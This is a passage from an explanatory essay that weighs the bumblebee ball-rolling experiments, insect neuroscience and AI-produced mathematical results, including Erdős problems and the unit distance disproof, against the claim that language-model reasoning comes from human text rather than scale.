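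## The bumblebees that moved a ball to reach a flower

Small artificial networks can solve puzzles without any text, but people design them for the purpose and train them on the same kind of puzzle. In June 2026, Bhambore, Akmeşe and colleagues reported in *Science* that bumblebees had solved a problem none of them had met before, using a ball as a step to reach a flower. Because bumblebees have such small brains, this result might seem to show that the reasoning of large language models must come from their text and not from their size.

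### A step up to the ceiling

The experiment copies a famous test of chimpanzees. In *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment*, Prisco describes how, more than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler put a banana out of the animals' reach and left boxes, poles and sticks lying around. The chimpanzees grabbed at the fruit without success, then stacked the boxes and climbed up.

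The researchers built a round arena 10 centimetres across and 3.2 centimetres high, too low for a bee to fly in and too high for a standing bee to touch the ceiling. The artificial flower on the ceiling was a blue ring that the bees had learned to associate with sugar. The floor had four pits, one of them directly under the flower. A bee could reach the flower by rolling a small foam ball into that pit and climbing on top. Each bee had one test of up to 15 minutes.

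The researchers compared three groups with different experience:

- The first group had found sugar in the flower when it was on the floor, with the ball nearby. They had then found the ball covering the flower and pushed it off to get the sugar.
- The second group knew the flower but not the ball.
- The third group knew neither.

About 75 percent of the first group solved the problem. The second and third groups did about equally badly. Prisco reports that they could not solve it, but *Bumblebees can spontaneously solve problems, study finds* (2026) reports that they solved it much less often than the first group.

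The bees had been trained to move a ball but not to solve the task, although news reports often described them as untrained. The University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science* quotes Bhambore as saying that the bees "had never been trained to roll the ball". But *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026), the researchers' data page, lists a training stage in which bees "displaced the ball to access reward". So the successful bees had already received sugar for moving a ball, but they had not put one underneath anything or used one as a step. In training, the bees moved the ball away from the flower, while the solution required bringing it to the flower, so a bee that simply repeated what had worked before would have failed.

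Loukola, the senior researcher, told Prisco that the bees first had to lose their fear of new objects, so bees that had never seen the ball may have failed because they were wary of it, whether or not they could have thought of the solution. A fourth group that was used to the ball but had never received sugar for moving it would show how much the earlier pushing contributed.

Persistence might also explain some of the successes. A bee that drops the ball into one of the four pits at random, gets it out and tries again has a 68 percent chance of using the right pit at least once in four tries. The first group did make more attempts than the others. They also handled the ball more efficiently, which random rolling wouldn't explain, but Loukola accepts that this experiment can't settle the matter. In WXXI News' *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps*, he says the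 bees might have been playing with the ball and solved the task by chance.

### When the bees couldn't see the flower

The researchers therefore repeated the test with a barrier that hid the flower from the ball's starting place. The bee had to find the flower, return for the ball, move it through a small opening and put it in the pit. In this experiment, 16 of 22 bees succeeded. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* presents this figure as the result of the whole study, but Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* correctly attributes it to the barrier experiment. The two experiments' success rates are easy to confuse because 16 of 22 is 73 percent and the rate in the first was about 75 percent. With so few bees, the true rate could be from about 50 to 90 percent.

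A bee could still glimpse the flower once it had brought the ball close to the opening. To prevent this, the researchers added more barriers, so that the ball had to pass through several compartments. They also tested some bees in the same arena without a flower. This time, bees moved the ball into the last compartment about as often without a flower as with one, and the difference was not significant.

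This result is the hardest in the study to reconcile with the claim that the bees were pursuing a goal, and most of the news coverage left it out. The researchers accurately report in their summary that bees "still succeeded" when the flower stayed hidden, but that success can't show the bees were trying to reach the flower if bees without one do the same thing. The groups may have been too small to reveal a real difference, or the bees in the empty arena may have expected a flower and carried the ball along as they searched for it. Either explanation would leave the claim defensible, but neither would make this result evidence for it.

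The last experiment is better designed. The researchers let 30 bees see the flower above one of two compartments. In the test, the bees had to choose which compartment to move the ball into, and they could not see the flower from where the ball started. Since the flower was on the left for some bees and on the right for others, a liking for rolling balls would not favour the correct side. The bees chose correctly 23 times out of 30. By guessing, they would do this well in only about one in 380 such experiments.

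Refractor's *Bumblebees can solve problems like big-brained vertebrates* reports that 16 of the 23 successful bees went to the correct side without trying the wrong one first. The other seven must have started towards the wrong side and changed course, because Refractor also reports that the trial ended as soon as the ball entered either compartment. The data page supports this, since it counts a bee as unsuccessful if the ball went into the wrong compartment and records corrections along the way separately. This matters because if those seven had put the ball into the wrong compartment and then taken it out, only 16 of the 30 bees would have chosen correctly at first, about what guessing would produce.

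The researchers also counted how often each bee inspected the area around each compartment, including between moves. Some bees may therefore have looked for the flower and then returned to the ball, in which case they only had to remember the flower's position for seconds rather than since the training. They would still have had to remember a hidden goal and move an object in relation to it.

### How much did the bees have to understand?

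Bhambore and colleagues think the bees' behaviour was goal-directed, meaning they moved the ball in order to reach the flower. Loukola told Prisco that the bees needed "to kind of understand the physics of the task", though he doesn't claim they think like people. Lars Chittka, who studies bee behaviour at Queen Mary University of London and had no part in the study, compares them to someone who notices a dead light bulb, goes to another room for a ladder and brings it back to the right place.

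Play is the simplest alternative explanation. Bumblebees roll balls even without a reward, so some of the ball movement in every experiment probably had nothing to do with the flower. Play could explain the result with several barriers and some of the successes in the first experiment, but it doesn't explain why 23 of 30 bees moved the ball to the side where the flower had been.

Learned association explains more, because moving the ball had led to sugar before, which gave the bees a reason to move it again. If a bee also finds it rewarding to approach anything blue, every push towards a visible flower brings a small reward, and the bee can steer the ball to the right place without planning anything. The single barrier and the two compartments were meant to rule out this kind of steering, and they did so for the first part of the journey.

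A third possibility is that the bees generalised from their training by combining two things they could already do. They had learned to move the ball, and foraging bees are very good at returning to a place where they have found food. A bee that does both at once arrives under the flower with a ball, and might then climb onto the ball because it was trying to reach the flower. This new combination would be impressive in an insect, but it doesn't require the bee to have foreseen that the ball would make a good step.

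Pigeons can solve a similar problem by combining behaviours they learned separately. In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck at a small model banana. When the banana was then hung out of reach with the box elsewhere, the pigeons looked back and forth, pushed the box underneath, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned to push a box without aiming it at a target failed. The bees' performance is harder to explain by training, because nobody had taught them to aim the ball or climb on it. But the pigeons also looked as if they had suddenly understood the problem, and whether they did so depended on which behaviours they had learned beforehand.

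The researchers could test whether the bees understood why the ball helped by offering them a choice of objects, including some that would not work as a step. Bhambore told Scientific American that the group wants to try this. A bee that understood the problem should ignore a ball too small to reach from, while one that was only taking a familiar object to a familiar place might use it anyway. He also said that a few bees ignored the ball and tried to drink while hanging from the ceiling. The researchers counted these attempts as failures and left them out of the paper. If anything, they suggest that those bees cared more about the flower than the ball, but this evidence is anecdotal.

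### Counting with four neurons

An animal can sometimes solve a hard-looking problem with a very simple neural circuit. Researchers have trained bees to tell displays apart by the number of items on them, up to about four or five. In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy Enables an Artificial Network of Four Neurons to Estimate Numerosity* (2019), Vera Vasas and Chittka simulated a network of four neurons and found that it was enough for this task.

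The network could be so small because bees inspect items one at a time. A person takes in a display of four dots at a glance, but a bee flies close to the display, and each dot it inspects produces a similar change in what it sees. So the network only has to register each change and keep a running total, without recognising shapes or separating items in a crowded image.

The model shows that success in a counting task is weak evidence for an abstract idea of number, because a much simpler process would produce the same choices. It doesn't prove that real bees count this way or use only four neurons. The ball problem may have a similar shortcut. A bee that keeps track of the flower's direction while handling the ball wouldn't need to picture itself standing on the ball.

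The artificial networks that learned a shortcut for ABA patterns posed the same difficulty. Researchers detected that shortcut by changing values inside the network, and nobody has done anything comparable with bees in the ball experiment. The bees took the ball to a different place when the flower was moved from left to right, so their choices depended on the flower's position. But moving the flower changes what a bee sees without directly changing a value inside its brain.

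### What bees learn from one another

Other experiments show the limits of what a bee can solve alone. In *Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone*, Bridges, Chittka and colleagues (2024) gave bees a box with a rotating lid. A bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid and reach the sugar. Bees that had access to the box for days, but nobody to copy, never opened it.

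Even training bees to open the box was hard. The researchers had to add a temporary reward after the first step, then remove it once the bees had learned the whole sequence. About a third of the bees that watched these trained bees learned to open the box without ever receiving a reward for the first step.

Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues had earlier used an easier box in *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle box solutions via social learning*. Some bees opened this one without a demonstrator, though much less proficiently than bees that had one. Adding a single unrewarded step seems to have made the box too hard for bees to solve alone. This may help explain why bees could solve the ball problem, since the bees in that experiment had previously received sugar for moving the ball.

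Queen Mary University of London's *Ball-rolling bees reveal complex learning* describes an earlier study by Loukola and colleagues in which bees watched a demonstrator move the furthest of three balls to the centre of a platform. The demonstrator always chose that ball because the nearer ones had been fixed in place during its training. When the observers had their turn, they moved the closest ball instead, and they also used a ball of a different colour. They had learned what the demonstrator achieved and found an easier way to do it.

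This part of the research on bees most resembles the human-text account. Bees with the same kind of brain could open the two-step box only if others had shown them how, and they learned more from the demonstration than a set of movements. The parallel is limited because the bees watched a solution to the exact problem they had to solve, whereas a language model learns from descriptions of a vast number of problems. But the research does show that learning from others and solving problems flexibly can go together, even in an insect.

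### The circuits in a bee's brain

In November 2026, Chittka and Stanley Heinze of Lund University published a commentary in *Science* on how much of a nervous system an animal needs to be intelligent. They count an animal as intelligent if it copes with new situations by using cognition rather than instinct or trial and error. Nautilus' *The Small But Mighty Brains of Bumblebees* (2026) describes the features of the bumblebee brain that they think might make this possible.

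The most important region is the mushroom body, which stores associations such as that between a colour and sugar. It does this with neurons called Kenyon cells, and a bee has about 50 times as many of them as a fruit fly. Chittka and Heinze suggest that as the mushroom body became more complex, it may have developed circuits like those of the hippocampus, which is important for memory in mammals. Such circuits could recover a whole memory from part of it, a process called pattern completion. A bee that saw one wall of a familiar arena might then recall where the flower was.

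Bumblebees also have more wiring for navigation than fruit flies do, which would be especially useful in the ball problem if, as suggested above, the bees solved it by taking the ball to a remembered place. They have a more elaborate system of chemical signals that adjusts how circuits respond, which may help a bee treat two similar situations differently.

These are hypotheses about which circuits could produce the behavior. Researchers have not yet recorded a bumblebee's brain activity while it moves the ball. Chittka and Heinze also leave open whether bees evolved new circuits or gradually enlarged the ones that other insects have. The answer matters to the dispute over scale. Loukola told Scientific American that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive ability, but if bees remember more than flies partly because they have more Kenyon cells, then size does matter among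 insects.

### From bees to language models

Writers on artificial intelligence have used the ball experiment to question the pursuit of ever larger models. *The Bumblebee Challenge to Artificial Intelligence*, a blog essay that its author drafted with help from ChatGPT, contrasts the bee's million neurons with the human brain's 86 billion and suggests that intelligence may depend less on size than on organisation. The essay doesn't credit the models' abilities to their text. A supporter of the human-text account could take that further step with the following argument:

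1. Bumblebees solve new problems with about a million neurons and no text.
2. So flexible problem-solving needs neither great size nor human language.
3. So the reasoning of a large language model must come from its text.

The first statement is true if "new problems" means problems like the ball task. Even on the most modest explanation, the bees combined familiar actions in a way they had not practised.

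The second conclusion follows only in a weak form. A single example refutes the claim that all flexible problem-solving needs a large brain, but it does not show that a small brain can solve every kind of problem. Proving a theorem or planning a train journey may need language, far more capacity than moving a ball does, or both.

The third statement does not follow from the first two. The bees had no text either, so if their success rules out size as the source of a model's reasoning, it rules out text for the same reason. Someone could just as well use the first two statements to argue that a model's reasoning must come from its size, so they support neither conclusion.

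Something that isn't necessary in general can still have an effect in a particular case. Some people learn to swim in a lake with neither a coach nor a pool, but a swimmer who had both may still owe her skill mainly to the coach, to the hours in the pool, or to the two together. In a language model, the design of the network, the task of predicting the next token and later training by reward may also contribute to reasoning, along with size and text.

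Bees differ from language models in size, in what they learn from, in the design of their brains and in having bodies, so comparing the two can't show which of these differences is responsible for any difference in how they reason. That would take an experiment that changes one of them and keeps the others the same.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

The contrast in size is also less clear than it appears. Comparisons usually set a bee's neurons against a model's parameters, but most parameters are the strengths of connections between parts of a network. The closest thing in a brain is a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. A bee's brain has roughly a billion synapses, about a thousand for each neuron.

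GPT-3's apparent size depends heavily on which unit is counted. Its largest version has 96 layers, each with 49,152 artificial neurons in addition to its attention heads, or about 4.7 million neurons in all.

| Comparison | Bumblebee | GPT-3 | GPT-3 is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee's neurons with model's parameters | 1 million | 175 billion | 175,000 times |
| Bee's synapses with model's parameters | 1 billion | 175 billion | 175 times |
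| Neurons with artificial neurons | 1 million | 4.7 million | 5 times |

The comparison of synapses with parameters is the most reasonable of the three. A bee has about as many synapses as the smallest language models in common use, such as the billion-parameter OLMo model, have parameters.

Even this comparison is rough. A parameter is a number that stays fixed after training, and the network multiplies by it each time it processes a token. A synapse can change strength from moment to moment, and its effect depends on the timing of signals and on the surrounding chemicals. A living neuron also does more than an artificial one, which adds up its inputs and applies a simple formula. One synapse may therefore be equivalent to several parameters, though nobody knows how many.

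A language model's size is also a poor guide to how many parameters reasoning requires, because many of its parameters help it store facts, spell words and write in dozens of languages. A bee needs none of this, and a model that had to solve only the bee's problems could be much smaller. The Tiny Recursive Model shows that some puzzles need few parameters.

### What evolution had already done

A supporter of the scale account can object that the bees only look like quick learners because their training took place before they were born. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) gives the best-known version of this argument in *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains*. A spider can hunt soon after it hatches and a colt can walk within hours of birth, before either has had time to learn these things from experience. Zador argues that most animal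 behaviour depends on wiring that evolution selected, and that training an artificial network corresponds to evolution as much as to learning within one lifetime.

He describes two nested processes. Within its lifetime, an animal learns by adjusting its synapses. Across generations, natural selection changes the genes that determine how the brain develops and what the animal can easily learn. The 2026 bees were only a few weeks old and had no experience of the problem, which is why Loukola calls them "truly naive". But they began life with good control of their eyes and legs, a brain that quickly associates colours with food, and circuits for returning to places they have visited. All of these traits came from natural selection acting on an enormous number of insects.

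The bees can't have inherited the solution itself. James Nieh of the University of California San Diego told Prisco that bees don't normally move objects to make platforms. Genes also have very little room for ready-made solutions, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. A bumblebee's genome has about 250 million letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 60 megabytes. Specifying which of a million neurons a synapse connects to takes about 20 bits, so a list of connections for a billion synapses would fill 2.5 gigabytes, about 40 times what the genome holds. The genes can only contain general rules for growing a brain. Zador suggests that this limit may be an advantage, because it favours wiring rules that work in many situations.

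Pretraining has no such bottleneck, because it sets every parameter of a language model directly. A model can therefore store many specific facts and phrases, which is one reason to suspect that it reproduces them. A bee inherits no comparable store, so its success with the ball is harder to attribute to retrieval than a model's success with a familiar puzzle.

Scale includes the data and computation used in training as well as the size of the network. If evolution counts as training, the bee is no longer a clear example of problem-solving at small scale, and the ball experiment is evidence only against the idea that problem-solving needs a very large network. A small network might still need a very long period of training, possibly millions of years.

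Not all flexible problem-solving comes from human text. Even if bees inherited the ability, their ancestors had no human text to learn from. But the human-text account is only about language models, which have no evolutionary history of their own. Their training data or network design must supply whatever a bee gets from its genes, so human text may have to provide much of what natural selection gave animals.

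### Moving a ball and reasoning in words

The ball problem had only a few parts, all physically present. The bee had to find the flower, keep track of where it was, bring the ball and climb. If it made a mistake, it could see or feel the result and correct it. A person working out whether a train leaving at 9:40 will arrive by 11:00 doesn't have the train in front of them. They have to treat numbers as times, do a calculation and compare the result with a limit, with no physical sign if they make a mistake.

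Words also let us change a problem without changing the surroundings. We can ask what would happen if the train left ten minutes later, if it didn't run on Sundays, or if clocks counted in base 9. Each question needs the same general abilities, applied to conditions that may never have existed. The researchers gave the bees one unfamiliar arrangement of mostly familiar objects and had no way to ask them about other arrangements.

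For these reasons, the ball experiment provides little evidence against Rothschild's claim about language. To challenge the claim with bees, researchers would have to show that bees can apply a solution from one kind of problem to a very different one, for instance by using something they learned from the ball to open the two-step puzzle box.

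## Mathematical results that were not in the training data

Mathematicians can give language models problems that nobody has solved, whereas the researchers who gave the bees their problem already knew a solution. A model can't recall an answer that no text contains, although its training data may describe every method it needs.

It can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already known. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite a spectrum described by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from the literature. Towards the other, it applies or combines known techniques in a way that would count as research if a person did it.

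### Solutions that already existed

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website as open or solved. GPT-5 found published solutions to some problems that Bloom had marked as open because he didn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the OpenAI researchers admitted their mistake and deleted most of the posts.

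Finding those papers still took some skill. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) calls this "deep literature search". The model matches concepts rather than wording, so it can connect a question to a paper from another field that uses different terms.

Others soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-written proof of Problem 333, presenting it as the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved alone. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By 4 January, Barreto and his friend Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. That month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems that Bloom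 had listed as open. Their model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

Companies usually announce their successes without disclosing how many problems they tried. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, introduced a test that also counts failures. For this test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a leading journal.

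Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computation and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so a correct guess about whether the conjecture was true earned no credit.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. These are its results on all five, including the benchmark run:

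| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Astra's six consecutive solutions to Problem 74 are hard to explain as lucky recombinations, which is what the reproduction view implies such results are. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving the problem would succeed in all six attempts only about one time in 700. Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the six solutions contain three distinct arguments, so Astra wasn't repeating a single stored proof. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

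Problem 1 is about sets of positive whole numbers in which any two different selections have different totals. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Bohman had brought the fraction down to about 0.22, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that it can be as small as one likes. Astra's first solution cost $405, so Epoch AI did not count it towards the benchmark score.

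The low score probably understates what the models can do, because a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Lean's library lacks many standard theorems, so a model has to prove any missing theorem it uses. The best-known AI solution to an Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

### A proof that mathematicians have checked

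That solution concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946. If you place *n* points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2*n*, because each point away from the edge has four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. The number 65 equals both 4² + 7² and 8² + 1², so by Pythagoras's theorem each point well inside a grid has 16 others at a distance of √65 steps. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives nearly 8*n* pairs when the grid is large. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give even more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly with *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n*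 is large enough.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. For arbitrarily large *n*, it gives arrangements of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε unit-distance pairs, where ε is fixed at about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. With an ε that small, *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the formula guaranteed even 2*n* pairs. But the conjecture was about *n* growing without limit, so even this ε refutes it. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

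The proof starts from Erdős's grid. Treat each grid point as a number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. In this number system some primes split into two factors:

- 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*)
- 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*)

Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives 4 + 7*i* or 8 − *i*, depending on which factors are chosen. These products correspond to the two ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices. Erdős used more and more primes, but larger primes require a larger grid, which keeps the gain small.

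OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. In a larger system, the same prime can split into more pairs of factors, and choosing one factor from each of *f* pairs gives 2^*f* combinations. Some combinations don't correspond to a number in the system, and the points may become too sparse. The model therefore used an infinite sequence of systems that limits both problems, with enough primes for the extra combinations to outweigh them. Numbers in these systems have many coordinates, and the final step keeps only enough of them to place each number in a plane while preserving the unit distances.

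Some made-up figures show why this works. Suppose the construction has 1,000 to the power *f* points, each with 2 to the power *f* partners at unit distance. Since 2 is roughly 1,000 to the power 0.1, each of the *n* points has about *n* to the power 0.1 partners. The number of pairs then grows roughly as *n* to the power 1.1, which would refute the conjecture. The real figures are far less favourable, but the reasoning is the same.

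Software has checked the proof too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a Lean version of 14,831 lines that assumes only two results from earlier papers. The 1.2-million-line version is much longer mainly because it also proves a deep result that Lean's library lacked.

### How much of the proof was new

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Mathematicians had built infinite sequences of number systems with the required properties and used them to study error-correcting codes and dense packings of spheres. Others had counted the numbers of size 1 in a fixed system. Alon and colleagues say a new ingredient was letting the system grow without limit.

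Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, explains why people might have missed this step. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Every such system gives essentially the same number of pairs as the original grid, so there is no sign that a sequence of larger ones would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but he was daunted because such calculations take a long time and often fail.

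The experts disagreed about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that AI models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom was less surprised once he learned that the construction was a natural, but far from trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid. He writes that to find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that experts with the right mix of knowledge would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long on the problem as they did studying the model's proof. But she adds that without that proof, nobody would have had much reason to assemble such a group.

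The model's written reasoning helps explain its success. Shankar reports that it spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample, tried ideas from many areas of mathematics and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. Victor Wang thinks the reasoning probably shows that the model drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna about suitable sequences of number systems. The human-text account predicts a result like this, which came from combining methods people had already described.

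A second system later took a similar approach. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes 15 rounds of work by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, without internet access, that produced a 22-page draft with the central structure of OpenAI's solution. However, the people who ran it knew that the conjecture was false, and the prompt may have reflected that. Gemini's draft has also been checked less thoroughly than OpenAI's proof.

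In August OpenAI announced ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company initially said there had been no progress on the main results for these problems in at least a decade. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A proof can therefore be new even if its most important idea came from earlier work, and it may take a specialist to notice.

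### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative said that about half the results were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

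Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof by late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects errors in some of the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean. Even for the checked proofs, someone still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem and that no earlier paper solved it.

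Epoch AI's list offers a partial check, because Bloom chose the 68 conjectures before OpenAI published the manuscripts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release, and Epoch AI links to the Lean proofs. OpenAI was free to choose its own budget and methods, so this total isn't comparable with Astra's two out of 68.

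Nobody can calculate a success rate from the release. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Some of the questions are so specific that some mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself. Answering such a question is weaker evidence of ability than solving Problem 1, which people had been working on since 1931.

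### An enzyme system that someone else was studying

Novelty is harder to establish when the earlier work is unpublished. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual genetic system in viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 copies of Claude, working as agents, spent 21 hours searching DNA databases for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the agents picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for one of them. Biologists had already identified that enzyme, and Anthropic claimed to have discovered only the surrounding system, whose function is still unknown.

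Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had been studying the system for four years and had found the same pattern more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published its work but had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on those conversations. Anthropic replies in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work.

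Mestre and Anthropic could both be right about how they found the pattern, since it was in the databases and two groups could have found it independently. Anthropic has not described its exact prompts, so outsiders cannot easily judge how far its scientists guided the search. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge made a similar complaint about OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. They alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

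### How a model can outplay its teachers

A model that imitates people may be able to do better than any one of them, because combining several people's judgements can give better results than relying on one person's. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right 21.6 percent of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority is right about 65 percent of the time. With 11 such judges, the figure is about 75 percent. Voting doesn't help if the judges all make the same mistakes.

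Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a similar effect in chess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in records of online games. The models received no rules and no player ratings. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

The effect depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely choices. Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move and 10 percent make each of six blunders. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them perfectly plays the best move 40 percent of the time. At a temperature near zero, it almost always plays the most common move, as if the players had voted, and here that is the best move.

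At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95 percent against one rated 1000. The improvement came mainly from a small number of positions where avoiding a blunder made a large difference. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were less varied, since stronger players more often choose the same moves and may share the same weaknesses.

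They say their results show errors being removed and are not evidence of new abstract reasoning. A majority vote can't explain the unit distance proof either, because most mathematicians who had an opinion believed the conjecture. The model had to go against that view and connect two bodies of knowledge that few people have together.

### What a new result rules out

A model that produces a checked solution to an open problem can't have recalled the answer, provided that nobody had solved the problem before. It could still have used what Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", in which nothing ensures that the conclusion follows. But one wrong step invalidates a proof, so approximate retrieval should rarely produce a correct long one. According to Alon and colleagues, OpenAI's model produced the mathematics of the unit distance proof in one go.

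The company may have tried many problems and kept only the successes. This strategy is feasible because a program can reject thousands of bad proofs with little human effort. In Epoch AI's test, the models could also keep revising their work until Lean accepted it. But checking helps only if the model proposes a correct proof. If a proof had 100 steps, with ten plausible options at each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, far too many to try. The model must already be good at proposing steps, whether it learned this from human mathematics or through reinforcement learning.

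A new proof may consist entirely of known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may need only a small change to a familiar technique. The same is true of proofs by people, so a model that combines human methods can still be reasoning, but its proof is compatible with the human-text account.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, suggests measuring how far a proof goes beyond what experts already know by counting the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it, with more weight given to surprising hints. For the unit distance proof, the first hints might be to look for a counterexample, then generalise Erdős's grid, then try a sequence of larger number systems. Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short. He thinks a related result by Larry Guth and Nets Katz would need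 a much longer list because its ideas were less obviously connected to the problem.

A proof that needed many surprising hints would be harder to attribute to methods in the training text. Passing Hassabis's relativity test would require more, since the model would have to find new premises as well as work out their consequences. Gowers expects AI to solve many problems that people will struggle to dismiss as easier than they looked. Even those solutions wouldn't show how much scale contributed unless developers also disclosed how they had trained the models. OpenAI hasn't named the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts.

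## Does it matter where an ability came from?

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture combined methods that mathematicians had already published, so a sceptic might say that the reasoning in it was theirs and not the model's. One could say the same of nearly anything a language model does. Written out in steps, this argument from origin goes as follows:

1. A language model gets its ability from text in which people reasoned.
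2. A system that gets an ability this way can only reproduce what the text contains.
3. Reproducing other people's reasoning is not reasoning.
4. So the model does not itself reason.

The ability does come largely from human text, although training by reward adds something. But "reproduce" can mean copying a result or copying the method that produced it. Suppose someone photocopies a friend's household budget and also copies the spreadsheet, formulas included. Both copies come entirely from the friend's work, but if the rent goes up, the spreadsheet can calculate the new total while the photocopy will still show the old one.

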